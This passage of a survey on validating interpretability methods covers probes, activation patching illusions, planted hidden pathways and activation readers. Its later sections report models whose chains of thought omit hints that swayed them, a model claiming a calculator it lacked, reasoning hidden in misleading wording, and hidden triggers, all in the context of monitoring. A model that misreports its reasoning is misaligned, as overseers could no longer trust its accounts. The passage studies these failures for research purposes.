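| Share of top-activating inputs that fit the description | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Share of fitting inputs that activate the neuron | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Overlap (both, divided by either) | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half top-activating and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

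Most failures come from rare concepts. If a concept appears in 10 of 100,000 inputs, adding 10 wrong labels lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.99% but cuts the overlap with the correct labels from 1 to 0.5. This matters especially for sparse autoencoders, whose features are designed to be rare.

Sampling can create the same problem. Correlation is one of the best scores when computed on all inputs, but it fails when half the sample comes from inputs that activate the neuron strongly, which is how researchers often sample to save money. Korznikov and colleagues graded descriptions on 50 texts that activated a feature and 50 random texts that did not, which probably makes it easy for an overly broad description to do well. This grading may therefore explain some of the closeness they found between trained and randomised autoencoders.

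### Testing against a stated alternative

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. This means stating which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure error, and then reporting the remaining error and the uncertainty. The explanation also needs to be tested against an explicit alternative, known in statistics as a null hypothesis. Random guessing is usually too weak an alternative, because a probe can do better than guessing even on the activations of a random network.

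Suppose a probe gets 80% on a trained network, and the same kind of probe gets at most 74% on 19 copies with random weights. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it would come first with probability 1/20. That is the one-sided p-value, 0.05. In general, with B random networks, of which k score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

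p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If two of the 19 random networks had reached 80%, the p-value would be 3/20, or 0.15. The formula is valid for any number of random networks, but using more of them allows smaller p-values, which matters when testing many layers at once. The simplest way to keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% across 12 layers is to require a p-value of at most 0.05/12 for each layer, which takes at least 239 random networks.

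*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes on BERT, an older language model, using 100 random copies. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random ones at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. Other probes read the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model. The trained embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers lowered this to 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers ended significantly above the random ones. The model therefore seems to build some geographical knowledge as it processes a place name, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

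Random weights are only one possible comparison. A researcher can also randomise a single block, rotate the activations, shuffle the labels or use a checkpoint from partway through training, and each choice tests a different claim. The geography experiment kept the trained embeddings because its purpose was to test what the later layers add. Some of these comparisons need only one extra run of the network, so computation is a poor excuse for skipping them. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

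### What a check can settle

A tool that gives similar results on trained and random networks may be describing something real in both. A random network still transforms its input, and Heap and colleagues accept that a sparse autoencoder might describe that transformation faithfully. Most layers of BERT failed the part-of-speech test. They do contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already present in the embeddings, and the test undermined the claim that those layers had added it. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues criticize the scores, and both groups say this criticism isn't a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

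Claims about learned computation must pass this test, but passing doesn't prove them. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes could read whether a running count was odd or even almost perfectly, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at 50%. This rules out memorisation, but probing alone can't show that the network uses the information. The test also can't distinguish between several circuits that all beat the random networks, which is the identifiability problem from the previous section. The plain gradient passed the 2018 randomisation tests but performed near chance on images in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments.

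## Explanations checked against known mechanisms

Comparing a trained network with a random one can show that an explanation is too easy to produce, but it doesn't show what the right explanation is. Researchers can get an independent answer by predicting how a network will behave on new data and testing the prediction, building a mechanism into a network by hand, or choosing a task small enough that they can check every input.

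### Patterns that change with the data

Researchers often try to find out what a neuron does by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for a theme. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on the last layer of BERT. In Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about what a song meant. In Wikipedia passages, they were historical statements that began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have had a clear description of the neuron, but that description would have depended on the dataset.

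Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was the ten that most activated a neuron or a random draw. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets and 14% of the random ones. But they also saw one in 82% of the sets that most activated a random mixture of neurons, so the patterns didn't show that individual neurons were special. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

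Part of the cause is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so a simple classifier could tell the datasets apart from the activations alone. Within a region, nearby sentences resemble each other, so the sentences furthest out in any direction are often neighbours that share a topic. Differences between annotators also contributed, as one reported an average of 1.6 patterns per set and another 0.56.

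BERT does have some directions with a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, about a quarter of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Just under 2% showed it in all four datasets, far more than chance would produce. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tries to avoid the illusion by studying neurons that promote one particular next word, using text from several sources. It notes that a neuron that peaks in only one kind of text could still mislead.

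The same problem affects simplified versions of a whole model. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on tasks such as matching nested brackets and completing code. They then simplified the models' internal states by reducing the number of dimensions or grouping similar states. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar kinds of data but less well on systematically different data. Sometimes a simplified version failed on new cases that the original handled, and sometimes it did better than the original. The second kind of mismatch is arguably worse for an auditor, who would credit the model with a rule it doesn't follow.

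A simple model that closely imitates a network can also mislead people about the world. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained linear models to imitate small networks. On medical insurance data, the network explained 87% of the variation in real costs, and an ordinary linear regression explained 78%. The linear imitation reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but explained only 67% of the variation in real costs. Someone who wanted to know what drives costs would have done better to run the ordinary regression than to study the network through its imitation.

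This gap is partly specific to this network. If a network predicted the true average cost for every kind of customer, the best linear fit to its predictions would match the best linear fit to the data. So the 11-point shortfall must come from the network's errors, the way Eshbaugh fitted the imitation, or the limited sample.

In a second test, on Californian house prices, Eshbaugh trained on the middle 80% of incomes. The imitation matched the network about equally well in this group and in the richest 10%, scoring around 0.65, where 1 is perfect. But its error on real prices was 0.20 higher than the network's in the middle group and 0.09 lower in the rich one. A faithfulness score can't show this difference because it measures agreement with the network, which itself did much worse on expensive areas.

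### A patch that works by the wrong route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how one kind of activation patching can succeed at a place the network doesn't use. Interventions can therefore mislead, although they should be more reliable than reading patterns off examples because they test what causes the output.

Suppose one component of a network has a hidden state of two numbers, (d, c). The number d is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The rest of the network reads only c, which is 0 on every real input, so this component has no influence on the output. If the network uses the concept, it gets that information from somewhere else.

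Researchers often patch along a direction, replacing only the part of the state that lies along it. For example, they might patch along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 from a run with the concept, where the state is (1, 0), into a run without it, where the state is (−1, 0).

1. The state (1, 0) has a component of 1/√2 along v, and (−1, 0) has a component of −1/√2.
2. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 · v = (1, 1).
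3. The new state is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The diagonal patch sets c to 1, so the output changes as if the concept were present. Copying d alone would give (1, 0), copying c alone would leave (−1, 0), and copying the whole state would give (1, 0). All three leave c at 0, so the output doesn't change. The diagonal patch works because it uses the information in d to change c, which affects the output, although real inputs never connect the two. Makelov and colleagues call d *causally disconnected* and c *dormant*. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the network stores the concept along the diagonal.

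They found the same thing in GPT-2, on sentences from the two-names task, where the model has to name the recipient. Earlier work had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record which name came first, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that record to copy the right name. The information passes between them through the *residual stream*, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Layer 8 also contains a block of 3,072 neurons that contributes almost nothing to the task. The block's output has only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the directions in its activation space have no effect on anything later.

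Makelov and colleagues looked for the name-order signal with *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses training to find the direction along which a patch best produces the desired answer. The table shows how much of GPT-2's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patched model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
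|---|---|---|
| The whole block of neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The effect in the block depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and it vanishes when the whole block is patched. The effect in the residual stream remains in both tests, although no part of the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so Makelov and colleagues instead removed whatever the name-copying heads can't read. When they replaced the block's weights with random numbers, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect.

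The random-weights result suggests that such directions come mostly from geometry. When two components exchange a signal through the residual stream, any block between them responds to it, partly in directions that nothing reads. The block also has a direction that would write the signal if anything activated it. Adding an unread direction that responds to the signal to this inactive one produces an illusory direction. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect one in most blocks between two communicating components.

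This would explain why researchers can make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing the weights of one block, even one that doesn't appear to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that, across a range of middle layers, these edits act almost like a patch along a single direction. When they removed that direction's disconnected part, the edit raised the false answer's score by less than a thousandth of the possible amount. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

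### Whether it is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" and most of the evidence for it.

Their simplest objection is that flipping 4.2% of answers does not count as a finding, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. In their own runs, DAS flipped about 4% of answers in the block and 70% in the residual stream, so it already identifies the right place when judged by flipped answers. They add that measuring the model's preference for the right name can mislead. A patch that lowers that name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% removes half the preference but changes no answers.

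But GPT-2 is rarely so close to a tie. On average it favors the right name by about 33 to 1, and removing 47% of that preference, measured in log-odds, leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues also point out that several components often carry the same signal, so three patches of this strength would together flip the answer.

The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions can make a model return one known answer, and that none of them would work for other facts. This criticism doesn't apply to the name experiment, which was tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

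Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions can reject a correct explanation. Their example is a toy network from the original paper that copies its input x. Its three hidden neurons hold (x, 0, x), and its output is the third plus twice the second, so the third neuron carries the signal. With x = 1, patching in that neuron's value from a run with x = 5 gives an output of 5. But removing the disconnected part of that neuron's direction and patching along what is left gives only 1.8, so the third neuron would count as an illusion under the test.

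This calculation leaves the remaining direction at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length 1, and rescaling to that length makes the output 5 again. But the illusory diagonal through the first two neurons also gives 5 when treated the same way. The toy network can't show whether the test works, because a network with one output has only one connected direction, and every candidate is reduced to it. GPT-2's block has up to 768 connected directions, so the test could separate good candidates from bad ones there.

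Neither side disputes that such directions are common. Wu and colleagues regard them as facts about how networks represent things, which a good method should find. Makelov and colleagues admit that rotating the toy model's hidden layer makes the illusory direction look like the real one, and that the block in GPT-2 could contain two genuine signals that normally cancel. They think such a pair is unlikely, because every block along the path would then need one, and because the effect appears even with random weights.

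The patch is good evidence that somebody can control the output from the block, but weak evidence that GPT-2 stores the order of the names there. A second check of the kind in the table only requires patching the whole component and then patching the direction without its disconnected part.

### States the network never reaches

No real input produces the patched state (0, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions normally produce such states. Suppose a different network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Some combination of this kind falls outside the natural region unless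 that region is a box aligned with the coordinates.

Grant and colleagues also found in practice that patching with average differences, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder and using a variant of DAS all moved the activations away from their natural distribution. Often this does no harm, because later layers ignore the change. But the unnatural state can activate a hidden pathway, which then produces the expected answer or causes a side effect that nobody tests for. The researchers could not say how to tell harmless cases from harmful ones, and in an ordinary network nobody has the correct labels.

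### Planting the answer

Researchers can get those labels by building the mechanism into a network. Some compile a program directly into the network's weights, and others train small transformers to contain a chosen circuit, as in the benchmark InterpBench. Because these networks were made to be explained, they may be tidier than real ones. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) instead added hidden pathways to four existing language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

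They used two tasks with simple answers. In one, the model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the other, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Each planted unit computes

a(x) = max(0, u · x − b),

where x is the input to a later layer, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly more than the largest value of u · x on any of the benchmark prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them and the model's answers stay the same. It becomes active only if an intervention pushes x beyond its usual range. Liu and Chen ran each intervention with the pathways on and off, and if a successful intervention failed once they were off, it had worked by the wrong mechanism.

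The experiments used about 1.4 million interventions in total, all in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as the safer place to use DAS. The table covers planted pathways that push at least some neurons outside their usual range, and shows the share of DAS successes in which these pathways produced most of the effect.

| Model | Pronoun task | Verb task |
|---|---|---|
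| GPT-2 | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

DAS is trained to produce the right answer and uses whichever route is easiest, so a high success rate didn't show that it had found the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen then prevented it from using the main directions in which the activations vary or the direction it had found in the unmodified model. On the pronoun task, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, mostly through planted pathways.

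Measuring how far patched activations lie from natural ones, and distrusting the distant cases, did not screen out wrong-mechanism successes on the pronoun task. Two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying them, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while the real mechanism often needs a larger change.

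Their own detector forces each neuron in later layers back into the range seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on pathways that push individual neurons out of range. These scores make the detector look better than it is, because the test is close to switching the planted pathway off.

The harder case spreads the pathway over 128 neurons and keeps each one within its normal range, so that only the combination is unusual. In this case, the detector scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also moves the activity as a whole towards natural combinations did better on most tasks, scoring 0.73 to 0.85, but stayed at chance for pronouns in Qwen.

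Liu and Chen partly fixed this problem in GPT-2 by penalising DAS during training for causing unnatural activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied on easily visible pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the genuine directions, nearly all its remaining successes were still false. They haven't tested the penalty on larger models.

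### Three accounts of one small network

It should be easiest to settle on an explanation when a network is small enough to check on every input. The group-operation networks that Barez and colleagues cite are an example. A group operation combines two elements into a third. For instance, shuffling five cards in one fixed way and then in another is equivalent to a single shuffle. Five cards have 120 possible shuffles, which make 14,400 pairs, so a computer can run the network on all of them.

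In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained the networks using a branch of mathematics that represents each element as a matrix. In their account, the network converts both inputs into matrices and in effect multiplies them. In 2024, Stander and colleagues found a different structure in networks trained on shuffles of five and six cards. They concluded that the network sorts the shuffles into families, such as all those that put a given card on top, and works out the answer from the families the inputs belong to.

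In 2025, Wilson Wu and colleagues found structure that both accounts had missed and proposed a description that partly reconciles them. They turned this description into a proof that sets a minimum for the network's accuracy without running the network on every pair of inputs. An explanation that leaves out something important gives a weaker guarantee, so the strength of the guarantee is a test of how complete the explanation is. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

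The earlier work still has value, since the matrices and the families both describe something the networks do. But each team tested its explanation on a network with known weights and a task with known answers, and the tests still didn't reveal that the explanation was incomplete. Knowing the output for every input doesn't by itself establish how the network computes it, for the reasons the XOR circuits illustrated.

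### From small networks to large ones

A failure in a small or artificial network shows that a method can go wrong, but not how often it does. The patching illusion is more general than most such failures because it requires only a block of neurons between two communicating components, and large language models have many such blocks. Planted pathways are less representative, since Liu and Chen designed them to be easy to reach and real training might seldom produce anything similar.

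Success in a small network is harder to extrapolate. On the verb task, DAS mostly did not use the planted pathways in GPT-2, so a test on that model alone would have made the method look fairly safe. In the two 7-billion-parameter models, about half or more of its successes went through those pathways. Size may not be the reason, since the models also differ in their training.

Liu and Chen also applied their detector to the four models without planted pathways. For standard interventions, including ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on neurons outside their usual range. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS succeeded fairly often even when barred from its first direction and the single largest direction of variation, and none of its 2,232 successes across three tasks depended heavily on such neurons. The model probably spreads the real signal over several directions. In Qwen, under the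 same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task did depend heavily on them. These 49 are only candidates, because later layers may compensate when the detector restricts their neurons, which can exaggerate how much an answer depends on them.

Liu and Chen tested how informative a clean result is by running the same check on the models with planted pathways. It caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their usual range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination was unusual. The check also covers only ordinary neurons at the last position in the text, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention heads. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence against hidden pathways that push individual neurons out of their usual range, but almost no evidence about other kinds.

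## Explanations in words, from the model or about it

Someone has to interpret a circuit or a list of active features before it explains anything. A language model can write the explanation directly in clear English, and people can easily accept it without checking. Models learn to write from human text, so their explanations resemble the ones people give, regardless of what computation produced the answer.

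An explanation in words may come from the model under study or from a second model trained to describe the first one's activations. Either kind is hard to test. Researchers can test a proposed circuit by ablating its parts, but a sentence like "I compared both options and chose the safer one" doesn't refer to any part of the network, so someone must first decide what it predicts.

### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

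A *hint test* checks whether a model's chain of thought mentions a hint that influenced its answer. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers where the chain of thought mentions the hint.

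Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier rate, but Young used more explicit hints and broader judging criteria, and the model may have changed. Rates from different studies are therefore not comparable.

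Even within one study, the rate depends heavily on the judge. Young used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the main judge of whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure searched for keywords first and used a panel of three models only when it found none.

| Hint | Faithful according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
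| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint shows why the judges differ. A model may mention the professor in passing, then give independent-sounding reasons for the same answer. This passes the keyword search, but a judge checking whether the model relied on the hint may reject it. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the keyword procedure and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. Young did not check either method against human labels.

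A keyword search also found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the final answer will seldom learn about the hint. Young sees this gap as suppression, but it may also arise because the prompt asked for exactly one answer, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning.

By Claude Sonnet 4's count, about one in ten of all runs with a written hint ended in a switched answer and no acknowledgement of the hint. This failure rate covers only one planted influence, and a chain of thought that mentions the hint can still be wrong about everything else. Acknowledgement also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

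### Comparing the account with the activations

Researchers can also compare an explanation with the network's internals. Anthropic did this for the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path through the network estimates the sum while a parallel path works out the last digit, and together they produce 95. When someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and adding the tens. The network did not use this method, although it is a correct way to add. The model could have learned the explanation from people's descriptions of arithmetic, and learned the calculation separately by having to produce correct sums.

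Anthropic's circuit studies include faithful accounts as well. When the same model wrote out how to find the square root of 0.64, it did compute the square root of 64 internally. For the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the circuit suggests that it guessed. In another version, the user suggested an answer and the model fitted its steps to it. All of these are single examples, and the circuits come from a replacement model, with the limits already described.

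*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison on a larger scale, with questions that take two steps. For example, to name the home country of the director of *Persona*, a model can identify Ingmar Bergman and then recall that he was Swedish. The model answers, then explains its answer. Another language model extracts the intermediate name from the explanation. Bhan and colleagues then look for that name in the activations with Patchscopes, a method that inserts activations into a language model and has it generate text. If the name appears, the explanation counts as faithful. The last two columns cover only correctly answered questions.

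| Model | Questions answered correctly | Explanation gives the right intermediate name | Activations contain the name in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1% | 58.0% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6% | 74.0% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3% | 77.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 70.2% | 51.1% |

In all four models, the explanations were factually correct more often than they were faithful. But the faithfulness figures could be too low or too high. Patchscopes may miss a name that the activations contain, and, as with a probe, finding the name doesn't prove that the model used it. The language model that decodes the activations may also have learned who directed *Persona*, in which case it could produce Bergman's name without getting it from the activations.

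### How activation readers work

Patchscopes needs no extra training if the same model produces and decodes the activations. Other methods train a language model to decode them. In *LatentQA*, researchers start from conversations with a known property, such as the user having just asked for a paradox about quantum mechanics. They record the target model's activations and write a question about the conversation, along with its answer. Then they train the decoding model to produce that answer from the activations and the question. *Activation oracles* are also trained on other tasks, such as predicting the surrounding text. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes them as fine-tuned copies of the target model that receive one list of activations for each token of the target model's input.

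This kind of training requires questions whose answers researchers already know. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement by training two models together at Anthropic. A *verbalizer* turns an activation into text, and a *reconstructor* tries to recover the activation from the text alone. The verbalizer's reward rises as the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction falls.

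| Reader | Input | Training target | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | An activation and a prompt | None, if both models are the same | A continuation of the prompt |
| LatentQA reader or activation oracle | Activations and a question | A known answer | An answer |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation and a fixed instruction | Text that allows good reconstruction | A description of four or five short passages |

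The autoencoder's reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read each text. The verbalizer's style, and perhaps some of its assumptions, come from these summaries. The finished autoencoders recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduces this only slightly, so there is little sign that the two models communicate in a hidden code.

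### Answers that don't come from the activations

Suppose the target model reads a sentence about Alice, and someone asks a reader of the target's activations which country she comes from. The reader might find the target's belief about Alice. Or it might recover her name and answer from its own knowledge, which would reveal nothing about the target beyond the text the target had read. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues designed controls to separate these possibilities in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025).

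Their simplest control gives a language model the original text and the question, but no activations. On six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% with this control. A LatentQA reader built from the same model, with access to the activations, also averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With the similarly sized Ministral, both readers did worse than the text-only control. Earlier work had used these questions to evaluate readers, but a high score on them isn't evidence that a reader has learned anything from the target's internals.

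A second control tests whether the activations simply carry the input text. Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input from the activations, then had an ordinary Llama model answer from the reconstruction. The Llama model did about as well on average as the LatentQA reader.

For the third control, Li and colleagues trained a target model on biographies of invented people, so that it contained information that the reader model lacked. When the details fitted common associations with the names, the LatentQA reader got the country of origin right 72% of the time. When they shuffled the details among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. With made-up names and made-up details, both LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes.

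These zeros don't prove that the readers failed to use available information. On a larger set of invented people, a linear probe on the target's activations scored only 18% to 38%, so the activations may have contained little of it. Li and colleagues got stronger evidence from the reverse experiment, in which they taught the invented facts to the reader and not to the target. A faithful reader should have scored zero, but the LatentQA reader scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing could account for some of this, but probably not for the highest scores.

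All the models in these tests were small, and most of the questions were about facts. But the problem could be worse when a reader starts as a copy of its target, as oracles and Anthropic's verbalizers do, because the two share nearly all their knowledge. A correct answer then doesn't show which model supplied it.

The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording raised or lowered scores by about 10 points. When they asked one oracle why a model had given a particular answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks, it invented a story about users choosing a memorable brand name. They consider such errors harder to spot than an autoencoder's, because the oracle can use the question to produce a plausible answer.

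An oracle's answers also come without any measure of confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate confidence, using target models trained to hold a secret word that never appears in their output. The best method was to have the oracle score each word on a list of possible answers. This also made the oracles more accurate, but it only works if the user can list the possible answers in advance.

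Reading a model's activations may sometimes be unnecessary. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports an informal check in which a model gave 14 details about the film *Her*, three of them false. The oracle, which reads the activations, flagged three statements, including two of the false ones. Asking the model itself follow-up questions worked about as well.

### Confabulation in unprompted descriptions

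A natural language autoencoder invents details even without a question to build on. In one example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the source text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly identifies the topic as someone's real name, but gives the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

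Lek and colleagues had a language model split the descriptions into separate claims and compare each with the source text. Across the four autoencoders that Anthropic has released for open models, the text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. But another language model, given only the descriptions, picked the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

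This is not an error rate for claims about the network, because a description that correctly reports a suspicion the model never wrote down would also count as unsupported. But nobody can check such claims directly, and the frequent errors about the text are a reason to be cautious about them.

More training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as their Claude autoencoders improved. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction got better. The models and judges differ, so both findings may be right. A false but related detail can still help the reconstructor, as when the name of the wrong king of a Korean dynasty points it to Korean history.

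True information can also go unrewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, always with length 1. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But if the reconstructor then guesses "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, which averages 2. With no description, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the verbalizer earns no extra reward for saying "horizontal".

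Lek and colleagues change the training so that the reconstructor also sees a noisy copy of the activation. If the copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" now helps, because it excludes up. In their tests, this slowed the growth of unsupported claims and kept much of the gain in usefulness. They acknowledge that the new reward could still favour unsupported wording, because it also measures only how well the text predicts the activation.

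Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting themes more than specific details, and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, which were more often true in their tests. But these claims don't independently confirm each other, because the same verbalizer reads all the activations and neighbouring activations carry similar information. Removing a claim and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets separates true claims from false ones on average, but is noisy for individual texts.

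Researchers can get causal evidence for a description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. Steering the model with the difference between the two sets of activations made it rhyme with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time. As with other interventions, the result supports the part of the description they edited but does not test the rest.

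### When the reasoning has to be written down

Despite these failures, a model may need text to solve hard problems. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can take before producing the next token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can continue from there. A long enough calculation therefore has to pass partly through the text, where someone can read it. Hint tests don't cover this case, because a model can copy a suggested answer without writing down any intermediate steps.

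The two-step questions in *NeuroFaith* fit this argument because the models had to answer before writing and mostly failed. The activations contained the correct intermediate name in 47% of Gemma 2 27B's wrong answers, so the first step may have succeeded and the second failed. The model might also have lacked the second fact.

Even text that a model needs for its reasoning can mislead, since models can encode reasoning steps in words that appear to mean something else. But Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that a chain of thought can be unfaithful in places and still reveal enough for a monitor to catch unsafe behaviour.

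In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported internal representations tied to what a model can put into words. Such representations would give both written reasoning and activation readers real information to use, but other information may remain inaccessible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger that it can't describe, although mechanistic methods can detect it.

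How much a monitor can learn from reasoning text also varies by model. In September 2026, OpenAI found the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model less monitorable. Monitorability may also depend on whether developers keep reasoning text out of the training reward.

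## How people respond to explanations

An explanation's practical effect, whether or not it is faithful, depends on what people do with it. Researchers measure this by randomly assigning people to see an AI system's advice alone or with an explanation, then comparing their decisions. Ideally, the explanation helps people follow good advice and catch bad advice.

People's average accuracy can rise even when an explanation leads them to accept more wrong answers. Suppose a system answers 84% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and people accept 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. They are then right 83.6% of the time. If an explanation raises those acceptance rates to 95% and 70%, their accuracy rises to 84.6%, although they overrely on the system much more.

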